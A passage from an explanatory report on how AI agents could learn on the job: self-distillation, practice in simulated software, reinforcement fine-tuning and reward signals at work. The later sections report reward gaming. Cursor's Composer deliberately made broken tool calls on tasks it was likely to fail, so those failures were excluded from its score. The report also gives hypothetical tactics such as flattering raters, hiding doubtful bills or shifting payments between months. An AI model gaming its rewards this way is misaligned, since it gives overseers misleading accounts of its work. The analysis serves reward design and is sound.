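Here θ stands for the student's weights, *t* for a position in the attempt and *v* for a possible next token. After reading the task and the attempt so far, the student assigns *v* the probability *p*ₜ(*v*). The teacher, which has also read the session's context, assigns it *q*ₜ(*v*). The sums run over every position and every token in the vocabulary, and E is the average over attempts the student might write. The inner sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they match.

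Suppose the student's attempt is three tokens long: "Post", "to", "maintenance". The owner's correction makes no difference to the first two, so teacher and student give the same probabilities there and the loss is zero. At the third position, the student gives "maintenance" a probability of 0.8 and "insurance" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If an update moved the student to 0.5 for each, the loss would fall to about 0.51. It would reach zero when the student matched the teacher's probabilities without the correction in its context.

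So the update concentrates on the one word the correction changes. The practice tasks still need variety, because if they all involved insured repairs, the student could reach a low loss by never using the maintenance account. Mixing in ordinary repairs, where teacher and student both already predict "maintenance", would prevent this.

The method needs no outside reward because it derives one from the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward for each token, the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. In the example, the reward is ln(0.1/0.8), about −2.1, for "maintenance" and ln(0.9/0.2), about +1.5, for "insurance". A thumbs down on the whole attempt would penalize "Post" and "to" as much as "maintenance". Someone still has to decide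 which sessions are worth learning from, and in Patel's sketch of late 2027 the user does so with a weekly verdict.

In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues swapped *p* and *q* in the formula, which worked better than the version their theory supported. They also set the teacher's weights to a running average of the student's recent weights, because training became unstable when the teacher used the latest ones.

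### How well it works with good examples

On the questions about natural disasters, Shenfeld and colleagues raised the share of fully correct answers to 89 percent with self-distillation, compared with 80 percent with supervised fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the articles indirectly, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025, the shares were 98 and 80 percent. The self-distilled model also learned the three skills one after another without losing the earlier ones.

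A model with fixed weights did slightly better than the updated one when it had the right article in its context window, answering 91 percent of the direct questions and all of the indirect ones. Updating the weights would have an advantage where the document is hard to find or too long to keep in context, but this test excluded those cases because it always supplied the right article.

The teacher also had more help than an employer would give. On a test of calling software tools, the model succeeded 42 percent of the time alone and 100 percent of the time as a teacher, but the teacher had a correct answer to the same task in its context. On the disaster questions, the student scored 89 percent when the teacher had both the article and a worked answer, and 75 percent when the teacher had only the article. An owner's remark about one garage bill is more like the article than the worked answer.

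Larger models gained more from the method. With 3 billion weights, the student did worse than with supervised fine-tuning, but with 7 billion it did four percentage points better, and with 14 billion seven points better. This fits the method, which depends on how well the teacher uses its context. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, and the experiments trained all the model's weights rather than a small adapter. As a side effect, students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. In the previous section's tests with changing Wikipedia facts, however, self-distillation halved accuracy on facts that nobody had meant to change.

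### After the student's first mistake

The teacher has to judge the student's own attempt, even after it has gone wrong. Suppose the student posts the insured bill to maintenance, marks it as settled and starts a reply to the garage. The teacher can signal at the first wrong word that a different one belongs there, but it has to judge every later word based on a record in which the bill has already gone to the wrong account.

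Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, explain why the later signals help so little. After a mistake, the teacher's probabilities for the next token split between continuing the mistaken text and breaking off with a word such as "Wait". But the student's attempt is already written, so the following token is also part of the mistake, and the teacher may again favour "Wait". The student gets the same signal repeatedly and never gets the second or third word of a proper correction.

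Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured the effect on 200 mathematics problems. A teacher with the solution in its context ranked the solution's next token as most probable 80.4 percent of the time when it was continuing the correct solution, but only 6.5 percent of the time when it was continuing the untrained student's attempts. The gap probably overstates the problem, because once an attempt has taken another route, the original solution's next token may no longer be the right one. Still, the student would need to be fairly good at a task already for this kind of teaching to work well.

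Jiang and colleagues address this by having the teacher rewrite the student's whole attempt into a better one, then training the student on that version. They tested the method on 23 hard competition problems that a model with 8 billion weights had failed in all 16 tries. It solved nine, nearly twice as many as the best rival method. Yang and colleagues instead add some ordinary training on correct solutions, and reduce it as the student's attempts improve. That requires a correct solution, which the building firm's bookkeeper often won't have.

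Giving the teacher extra information can also harm the student. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, reports a study in which it made models that reason at length up to 17 percent worse in relative terms. The students learned to skip a stage of reasoning that they needed when they worked alone. Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite on medical questions, where a reasoning model rose from 31.2 to 43.7 percent, so the effect seems to depend on the model and on what the teacher sees.

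### When the teacher has learned something false

The loss doesn't compare the student's answers with the real ledger. If the owner says by mistake that the insurer pays every bill from one garage, the teacher will favour "insurance" for all of them, and the loss will fall as the student's answers move closer to the teacher's. A false note is easy to find and delete, but to undo a false lesson in the weights, the developer would have to restore an earlier adapter, losing whatever the model had learned since, or train the model again.

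Scattered errors do limited damage when self-distillation is designed to discount unreliable advice. *UniSD* (2026) tested this with science questions by showing the teacher a wrong answer in 5 to 20 percent of cases. These versions of self-distillation lost at most 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning on the same errors lost 5.2 points. A false workplace rule is harder to catch this way, because it applies consistently and the firm's files may contain nothing that contradicts it.

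Kongsilp studied what happens when false lessons build up. Small models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights did 30 tasks a day, many of them on a simulated shopping site, and each night trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own work, it improved and then declined. One separate judge mistook polite thanks for success, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, final results tended to be worse when a larger share of the attempts used for training had failed (rank correlation −0.81).

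Accurate lessons were not enough either. For two weeks, a more careful judge kept four of five runs close to the level of models trained on the true outcomes. But it produced few lessons, and by day 60 the results had fallen to the level of self-judging. These models were tiny and trained on their own accepted attempts without a teacher, so self-distillation in a larger model might hold up better. Still, the experiment lasted much longer than most tests of weight updating, which usually stop after one or a few rounds.

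Users could also manipulate the model deliberately. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training a model on users' follow-up messages, and warns that the method cannot by itself tell honest signals from hostile ones. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that repeated rounds of such training eroded models' safety behaviour even when the feedback was harmless.

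### Learning from one attempt at each task

In *CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service"), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains an agent while it works, with only one attempt at each task. The system stores every attempt with its score, and a second process uses these records to update an adapter, which then loads into the running model. Each attempt can contribute to many updates before the system discards it, so the agent learns more from limited experience. But old attempts come from an earlier version of the model and eventually harm training. With one of the algorithms, results improved as attempts were kept for more updates, up to 25, and then became unstable.

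The agent, based on Qwen3-8B, had to follow several complex rules while another model, which adapted as the agent improved, tried to talk it into breaking them. The agent trained on 100 scenarios, one group of 20 at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for the untrained model, the model with examples from earlier scenarios in its context, and the model trained with each of three algorithms. PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from a single score, while SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), gives the teacher written feedback on the attempt.

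| Method | Groups not yet seen | Loss on earlier groups | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | not reported | not reported | 27.2 |
| Examples in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The result for unseen groups matters most, because the final column includes scenarios the model had trained on. That result shows that a model can learn something general from a few dozen attempts, far fewer than the millions of interactions used to train existing products. It is the best evidence so far against the view that one workplace can never supply enough experience.

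But a program scored every attempt, and all the scenarios required the same skill, resisting manipulation. The building firm has no such program, and its work ranges from invoices to difficult phone calls. The rival that relied on context was also weak, because it had examples from earlier scenarios but no edited rules like those that helped the simulated bank's agent in the previous section. Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype.

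The experiment used two Nvidia H100 chips for one stream of work, one to run the model and one to train it. A provider could share the training chip among customers whose agents are busy at different times, but Fallah and colleagues did not test this.

### Practice in a copy of the workplace

A system could also generate its own practice instead of learning more from each real attempt. Patel calls this *dreaming*. In his 2026 essay, he imagined replacing the command that makes a coding agent summarise a long session with one that uses far more computing to simulate the user's work and train in that simulation. He took the idea from EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a person who had played for the same time, but it would have played dozens of simulated games for each real move. Patel called dreaming much more speculative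 than self-distillation, because the world is much harder to simulate than a board game.

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to the rehearsal half of this idea. Its method, ACuRL, trains an agent to use one program. The agent first explores the program freely and looks through documents of the kind people make with it. A task generator then writes 256 practice tasks based on what the agent saw. The agent attempts them in resettable copies of the program, an automatic judge scores the results, and a version of GRPO updates the weights. In the next round, the generator makes mastered tasks harder and breaks failed ones into simpler parts.

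Over three rounds, agents gained 3 to 29 percentage points in the programs they practised. An agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 15.3 to 24.2 percent on tasks in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, and from 9.7 to 26.9 percent in KAlgebra, a mathematics program. It then learned five programs in turn, and its average score across six programs rose from 22.0 to 31.7 percent without serious forgetting. The score for LibreOffice's presentation program reached 40.7 percent when each round used new tasks, but fell from 34.2 to 32.6 percent when the researchers reused the first round's tasks throughout.

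Practice also helped when the software changed. Updates, a move from Linux to Windows and a lower screen resolution cut scores by up to 51 percent, and further rounds of ACuRL recovered much of the loss. Employees' software changes too, so this is a useful kind of on-the-job learning, even though scores remain far below human level.

In the main experiments, GPT-5 rather than the agent wrote the tasks. GPT-5-mini judged the attempts, and its judgments matched people's on 93.7 percent of a sample. The agent still improved substantially when the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B replaced GPT-5, which suggests that the method does not need a stronger model to come up with tasks.

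ACuRL avoids the hard part of dreaming because LibreOffice serves as its own simulator. For the bookkeeper, a developer could copy the accounting program and the firm's ledger, plant errors and let the model rehearse the month-end close overnight. Pandya and colleagues' AI-built imitations of applications suggest that the model could rehearse even on software the developer cannot copy. Rehearsing with the late-paying property developer is different, because if the model also writes the simulated customer, more rehearsal only makes it more confident in its first guess about how the customer will behave.

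### Changing the architecture

Some researchers think that a standard network is the wrong place to store growing experience. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) objects that methods such as self-distillation keep adding lessons to a model of fixed capacity. Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in late 2025, divides a model into parts that learn at different speeds, so that some can absorb recent experience while others preserve older knowledge. Their language-modelling tests used networks of roughly a billion weights, far smaller than Llama 3 70B, so the results give little indication of how the design would perform in a leading model at work.

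### Whether any product does this yet

No widely used product appears to update a model's weights for a single user or firm based on ordinary use. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast in mid-2026 that nobody had yet seen models learn different things for different users through such updates, and Shenfeld and colleagues wrote in January that AI systems are static after release. Both statements predate the autumn of 2026, so a product may have launched since, and a company could also be making such updates without announcing them.

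Existing services offer parts of what Patel describes. Cursor's model learns from use, but all its users share the result. Commercial fine-tuning services change weights for a single firm, but usually as a separate project with prepared tasks. Trajectory, the startup that retrains customers' models from feedback at work, comes closer, but it is young and has no mass-market product.

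## Reinforcement fine-tuning on a firm's own workflows

Companies can already pay for *reinforcement fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model on records of their own past work, using a grader they write themselves. A firm's old cases become a private training environment, where the model can practise tasks that no laboratory would build an environment for. This combines elements of both routes, since the model learns one employer's standards before it starts the job.

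For reinforcement fine-tuning, a firm only needs a reliable way to judge the model's answers. It doesn't have to write out the reasoning behind each answer, as it would for supervised fine-tuning.

### From old contracts to a tuned model

Contract review suits the method because the text of a contract never changes, so a model can review the same one many times. Suppose a large construction company's lawyers have reviewed 400 contracts from clients over three years. For each one, the company has the original text, a list of the clauses its lawyers wanted to renegotiate, and the wording they proposed. Tuning a model to do these reviews would take six steps:

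1. The lawyers collect the cases and drop any contract on which two of them disagree. They set aside 40 contracts to check progress during training and the 60 most recent for a final test, which leaves up to 300 for training.
2. They write a grader. A program compares the clauses the model flags with those the lawyers flagged, and a second model compares the two sets of proposed wording.
3. The provider has the model review each training contract several times, and the grader gives every review a score between 0 and 1.
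4. The training program changes the weights to make the high-scoring reviews more likely, then goes through the contracts again.
5. The provider saves copies of the model along the way and scores them on the 40 contracts. The lawyers run the best copy on the 60 test contracts and read a sample of its reviews. For comparison, they run the untuned model on the same contracts, with the company's negotiating policy in its context window.
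6. The company puts the tuned model to work. When lawyers correct its reviews, the corrections become cases for the next round.

*Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its service, recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. It warns that, as in other reinforcement learning, a model that never succeeds at a task can't improve, and that lucky guesses harm training. If the model only had to answer "sign" or "don't sign", blind guesses would often be right, and training would reward the bad reasoning behind them.

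The company's records also don't show whether the lawyers were right. The lawyers may have fought for years over a clause that never mattered, and the model learns to agree with them either way. The negotiation after a review, in which a client may refuse or walk away, is still hard to replay.

### How a badly balanced rubric misleads the model

The grader has to combine several judgements into one number. Let *R* be the share of the lawyers' flagged clauses that the model also flagged, *P* the share of the model's flags that the lawyers agree with, and *W* the second model's score for the proposed wording. The lawyers worry most about missing something, so they first write

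score = 0.8 × *R* + 0.1 × *P* + 0.1 × *W*

Suppose a contract has 40 clauses and the lawyers flagged four, including one that makes the company liable for unlimited losses. Review A flags four clauses, three of them correctly, including the liability clause. Review B flags all 40. Review C flags three clauses, all correctly, but misses the liability clause. The table gives their scores under this rubric and two later versions.

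| Review | *R* | *P* | *W* | First rubric | Balanced rubric | Balanced, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three of four right, liability clause caught | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B: flags everything | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| C: no false flags, liability clause missed | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

Under the first rubric, the average score is about 0.81 and only review B scores higher. If the provider's algorithm credits each attempt by comparing it with the group's average, as GRPO does, the model will learn to flag everything. The lawyers would then have to read whole contracts again, while the training score kept rising.

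The balanced rubric gives *R* and *P* 0.4 each and *W* 0.2. Because it counts every clause equally, it gives the highest score to review C, which would let the company sign away unlimited liability. In the last version, the grader multiplies the balanced score by 0.3 whenever a review misses a clause the lawyers have marked as critical, and review A scores highest. Multiplying by zero would be riskier, because if the untuned model missed every critical clause, all its reviews would score zero and it would learn nothing from them. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends scores that change gradually for a similar reason. The last version is still imperfect, since review B scores slightly above the group's average of 0.53 and would be slightly reinforced.

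OpenAI's worked example, which trains o4-mini to answer questions about an invented company's security policy, has a milder form of the problem. Half the score depends on whether the model gives the right verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half on its explanation, which another model grades. A wrong verdict with a convincing explanation can therefore score as much as a correct verdict with a worthless explanation.

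The example also uses training to teach the model a policy it could simply read. The grader has the full policy, but the model gets only the question, so it has to learn the policy from scores alone. When the policy changes, the company would have to train the model again. It would do better to put the policy in the context window and use training for what the document can't convey, such as how strictly the company reads its own rules. Training can also teach a model to ask questions when it lacks context, as in another example from OpenAI (2025) that rewards this behavior.

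### What is on sale in late 2026

OpenAI previewed reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024 and opened it to verified organisations in May 2025, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. The company later extended it to agents that use outside tools during training, according to ZenML's summary of an OpenAI presentation.

OpenAI has since been closing the service. On 7 May 2026 it closed its fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini and its tuned versions to shut down on 23 October. Since o4-mini was the only model the public service offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, the shutdown effectively ended public access to the method, if OpenAI kept to the schedule. Active customers can start other fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, but OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1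 and its tuned versions eight days later. The notice covers only "self-serve" fine-tuning, so OpenAI may still tune models for large customers by private arrangement.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has instead expanded access. In April 2026, it made o4-mini training available from more than 13 of its cloud regions at lower prices and added new grading models (Microsoft, 2026). Amazon introduced reinforcement fine-tuning on its Bedrock service in December 2025 for its own Nova models. Two months later, it added open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from OpenAI and Alibaba, according to AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*.

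Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a more flexible tool called Tinker. Customers write their own training program and keep their data and grader on their side, while Tinker runs the chips. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Tinker offers open-weight models with 4 billion to a trillion weights. It also has recipes for other methods, including the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues developed. In July the company released its own open-weight model, Inkling. According to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'*, the company admitted that Inkling was not the strongest model available but presented it as a good starting point for customisation.

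Trajectory comes closest to training a model on its own work. Its software records what an agent did and how users corrected it, edited its output or rephrased their requests. Customers choose which records to use for training, and each new version must pass their tests and get their approval before release, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*. For Decagon, an early customer that makes customer-service agents, the system analyzes conversations that the AI had to hand over to a person, then retrains periodically to reduce similar failures, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026).

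Trajectory's $45 million round valued the 18-person company at $300 million, according to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*, citing TechCrunch. Trajectory names Thinking Machines, Applied Compute and Prime Intellect as competitors.

### Measured gains and costs

The best-known results, reported by VentureBeat, come from companies OpenAI chose to publicise at the 2025 launch. Accordance AI improved accuracy on tax analysis by 39 percent. Ambience Healthcare's model scored 12 points higher than physicians at assigning medical codes. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, raised its score for extracting citations from legal documents by 20 percent. SafetyKit, which moderates content, raised its score on a similar measure from 86 to 90 percent.

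These are a seller's figures about its best customers. Accordance's 39 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to about 56 percent or from 60 to 83. The summaries also don't show what careful instructions would have achieved with the untuned model. That comparison matters because written notes can produce large gains without training. In Tablan and colleagues' tests in a simulated bank, notes from corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by about 15 percentage points.

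Jesson, in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, reported a more independent test for TensorZero, a company that makes software for tuning models. He compared reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini with the untuned model and with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 mini, on three kinds of work:

- In extracting names and places from text, reinforcement fine-tuning on just ten examples improved the results. Supervised fine-tuning on 127 examples did better still and cost $0.41, against $65.07.
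- In command-line programming tasks, reinforcement fine-tuning on two conversations brought a significant improvement for $168.57, while supervised fine-tuning made results worse.
- In simulated customer service for a shop, reinforcement fine-tuning made the model worse, and supervised fine-tuning beat it.

The test shows that a good result can come from very few cases, and that a firm can pay for reinforcement learning and end up with a worse model than it started with. It can't show which method is better in general, because the training sets were tiny and the two methods started from different models.

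Training itself is fairly cheap. OpenAI charged $100 an hour, plus the cost of any grading model. One step of a 20-step job takes about 12 minutes in a sample log in its guide, so the whole job would take four hours and cost about $400. Forkast reported that training on Tinker cost $1.73 per million tokens in mid-2026, during an introductory discount. If the construction company's model read and produced 20,000 tokens per review and reviewed each of 300 contracts four times, one pass would use 24 million tokens and cost about $42. Ten passes would cost about $415, before charges for generating and grading the reviews. Larger jobs can cost much more, and Microsoft's service pauses any job that reaches $5,000, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*.

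Preparing the cases costs more. If a lawyer needs half an hour to turn each old file into a clean reference answer, 400 contracts take 200 hours.

These costs weaken Patel's objection to building a training loop for every small part of a job. A firm that already has records of its own work can train a small model on one narrow skill for hundreds of dollars and weeks of an expert's time. That is worthwhile for a task a department does every day, but not for a one-off question like the biologist's about macrophages.

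AI may also take over much of the remaining labour, as Greenblatt expected. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own errors. The work took 4 hours 17 minutes and cost $426. The company reports that the tuned model's prediction error on new data fell by about 15 percent. This is one vendor's demonstration on a very small model, and it doesn't show that an AI could decide what the construction company's lawyers would count as a good review.

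### Whether the next general model erases the gain

A firm can lose a tuned model when the provider retires the base model. The tuned model can also become unnecessary if a newer general model does the job as well without tuning.

In OpenAI's December 2024 demonstration, reinforcement fine-tuning raised the rate at which o1-mini identified the gene behind a patient's disease on its first guess from 17 to 31 percent. The larger o1 scored 25 percent. But OpenAI shut o1-mini down less than eleven months later. A customer who tuned o4-mini when reinforcement fine-tuning for it launched in May 2025 had about 17 months before the model's scheduled shutdown, and OpenAI suggested a newer general model as the replacement. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on a tuned model had been wasted.

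Tessl, a software company, argues that better general models have reduced the need for tuning. It notes that in 2025 OpenAI had compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and fine-tuning to a tailored one. But OpenAI's withdrawal is only weak evidence for Tessl's argument. A provider can close a profitable niche service because it wants the chips for something else, as one participant in the forum thread suspected. Microsoft also kept its versions of the same tools running.

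Harvey's result supports the objection better. Its tuned o4-mini was faster than GPT-4o at extracting citations but no more accurate. Forecasting is similar. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments had been a general model plus software that gathers relevant information. Mantic, a forecasting company, set out to do better by tuning.

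The best evidence on the other side comes from Thinking Machines' tests of two generations of its own small model. Inkling-Small scored 13 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and Inkling 2 Small scored 31, according to 智东西. Thinking Machines tuned both to analyse investments from public records of companies' earnings calls. The newer model needed 75 training steps to reach the level the older one had reached after 200, and it ended higher. The large improvement in general ability did not supply the skill by itself, but it greatly reduced the training needed to add it. These are the vendor's own figures for one task, and Thinking Machines had designed the newer model to respond well to tuning. They also don't show how a much stronger general model with good instructions would have done.

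Microsoft's customers provide some indirect evidence. Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reported that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of those two models, which dated from summer 2024. Either the tuned models still did something newer ones did not, or replacing them was too much trouble.

A new model would probably erase part of the contract reviewer's gain. A better general model will write better clauses and miss less, and it can read the company's negotiating policy. But it won't match how strictly these lawyers apply the policy to a client they want to keep, unless somebody trains it or writes that down. The company can still use the 400 cases and the grader to test whether the new model needs tuning and, if so, to train it again.

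### Who controls the data and the tuned model

The provider's terms determine how much of this the firm can take with it. Tinker's customers own everything they upload, and Thinking Machines promises never to train on it. Users can also download the models they have trained, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. But Tinker trains adapters, which work only with the base model they were trained on, so the firm can move its model to another host but can't transfer the skill to a different base model.

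A customer who tunes a closed model has less control. OpenAI lets only that customer use the tuned version, but runs it on its own servers and shuts it down when it retires the base model. In 2025 it offered half-price training to customers who shared their data to help improve future models. A firm that accepted would have helped build a general model that might later erase its advantage.

OpenAI checks each tuned model for 13 kinds of harmful output and blocks any that fail, while a company that tunes an open-weight model may have to do this itself, according to The Indian Express.

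The firm that tunes a model often isn't the one whose knowledge the model learns. Harvey sells to law firms, and Decagon's agents serve other companies' customers. If a model learns from the way one law firm's partners correct its drafts, a rival that uses the same product could benefit. To prevent this, the law firm would have to insist on a separate version, which is one of Forethought's two answers to companies' reluctance to share data. Sequoia Capital, which led Trajectory's latest funding round, reports in *Continual Learning* that a Trajectory co-founder has also discussed ways to learn from interactions without training on customer data.

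### Whether this is learning on the job

The first round of tuning is closer to training in advance, since the construction company's model learns from the lawyers' past work before it reviews any live contracts. Later rounds count as on-the-job learning in this report's sense, because the model improves from corrections to its own work and keeps the improvement in its weights.

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a limited kind of learning on the job, though, because people decide which task to improve, what a good answer is and when to retrain. A lawyer's comment on Monday doesn't affect how the model handles Tuesday's contract unless somebody also puts it in a note. Behdin and colleagues would object to people choosing when to retrain, but Trajectory's founders defend the human role, arguing that it makes their approach safer than AI that improves itself unsupervised. According to Inc. Russia,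 they compare a general model to a brilliant graduate student starting a first job in an economy that pays for thirty years' experience.

The comparison makes the current method look better than it is, because an experienced employee has learned hundreds of small things without anybody setting up a separate exercise for each. Reinforcement fine-tuning works best where a firm does one kind of task very often and can say what a good result is. For the small building firm's month-end close, three years of records would give only 36 cases, near the bottom of OpenAI's recommended range. To train the model to chase late payers, the firm would need another grader and another set of cases, and it has too few such cases.

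## What rewards an agent can learn from at work, and how they are gamed

A developer who writes the grader for a training environment before training starts can look for gaps in it, fix them and rerun the same tasks. An agent that learns from live work has no such grader, so its developer has to build a reward from things people do anyway, such as keeping or deleting an edit. Even self-distillation depends on these signals, because someone has to use them to choose which sessions to learn from.

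### What a workplace can measure

Ordinary work produces many signals an agent can learn from. Tablan and colleagues give as examples whether a customer accepts a solution, whether an employee edits the AI's draft before sending it, and whether a document passes a compliance check. The table compares the common kinds with a purpose-built grader. Its last column gives the easiest way for an agent to raise each signal without doing better work.

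| Signal | Delay | Noise | Who controls it | Cheapest way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader in a built environment | Seconds to hours | Gaps and errors in the tests | The developer | Exploit a gap in the tests |
| Accepted edits | Seconds | People accept without reading | The user | Propose only easy edits |
| Edits still in place later | Hours to weeks | People delete good work when plans change | The user and colleagues | Add harmless text that nobody bothers to delete |
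| Ratings | Minutes to a week | Mood, and few people rate | The user | Flatter, and leave out bad news |
| Follow-up corrections | Minutes to months | Silence may mean that nobody looked | Whoever checks the work | Make mistakes hard to notice |
| Business figures | A month to years | The market, the season, other staff | Several people, sometimes including the agent | Shift income or costs between periods |
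| A manager's judgement | Weeks to months | Few cases and uneven memory | The manager | Concentrate on what the manager sees |

Fast signals mostly record approval, as when a programmer accepts or rejects an edit in a second. Slower signals come closer to measuring results, but they are harder to learn from. The building firm may find out only once a year, from its accountant, whether its books were right, and by then the mistake could be in any of hundreds of entries. Developers favour the fast signals because a model needs a lot of feedback to learn, but these are also the signals an agent can most easily satisfy with work that only looks right.

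An agent can often move business figures directly, even though they seem more objective. Suppose the owner rewards the AI bookkeeper for the cash in the bank on the last day of each month. If it delays an $8,000 payment to the timber supplier by three days, into the next month, the figure is $8,000 higher but the firm is no better off.

Agents learn the most from corrections, as the tests in a simulated bank showed, because corrections include the right answer. But rewarding an agent for receiving few corrections is risky, because a bookkeeping agent that hides a doubtful bill under "sundry expenses" will receive fewer than one that asks about it.

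### How an acceptance rate favours easy edits

Suppose a coding agent has 100 chances a day to propose an edit to a programmer. Sixty are easy, such as closing a bracket. The programmer accepts 95 percent of these, and each accepted edit saves two seconds. Forty are hard, such as rewriting a function. The programmer accepts 40 percent of these, and each accepted edit saves a minute. Reading and rejecting a proposal takes five seconds.

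| What the agent proposes | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 73 of 100 | 73% | 15.7 minutes |
| Easy edits only | 57 of 60 | 95% | 1.7 minutes |

If the reward is the acceptance rate, training will push the agent to make only easy edits. The acceptance rate rises by 22 percentage points, but the programmer loses almost 90% of the benefit.

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, uses a better reward. In the simplified version that Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

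0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. In the example, an easy edit earns 0.70 points on average and a hard one 0.15. Proposing every edit earns 48 points a day, compared with 42 for proposing only the easy ones, so the agent no longer gains by withholding hard edits.

This reward still values a bracket more highly than a function. If the agent offers only the function's first line, which the programmer accepts 90 percent of the time, it earns 0.65 instead of 0.15. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated and takes the size of a suggestion into account.)

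A repaired reward could give one point for each line still in the code the next day and subtract two points for every proposal that the programmer rejects or later removes. If an easy edit is one line and 95 percent of such edits survive, it earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85. Suppose a hard edit is 20 lines, and the programmer removes a quarter of the hard edits they accept, so that 30 percent of those proposed survive. A hard edit then earns an average of 0.30 × 20 − 0.70 × 2 = 4.6, far more than the 0.7 for proposing only its first line.

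But this version rewards length. If the agent adds ten lines of comments to the function and the programmer is just as likely to keep it, the expected reward rises from 4.6 to 7.6.

GitHub has had both problems with Copilot, which also completes code. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It also began to track how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning then produced completions that were too long and had too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

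### Cursor's training on live users

Tab learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but each update is valid only if it uses suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. If the 21 percent fall in suggestions and the 28 percent rise in the acceptance rate are both relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. The figures don't show whether the accepted suggestions became easier to make.

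In March 2026 Cursor described doing the same with Composer, its agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulated coding environment can copy the programmer's computer well but not the programmer. So Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all of Composer's weights and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. A cycle takes about five hours.

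In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest for such a large amount of data. The signal is noisy enough that Cursor needs large batches to see progress, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to train on one firm's feedback this way.

Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which Composer gamed its reward. One was to deliberately make broken tool calls, such as a garbled command to open a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer learned to do this because Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so those failures could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

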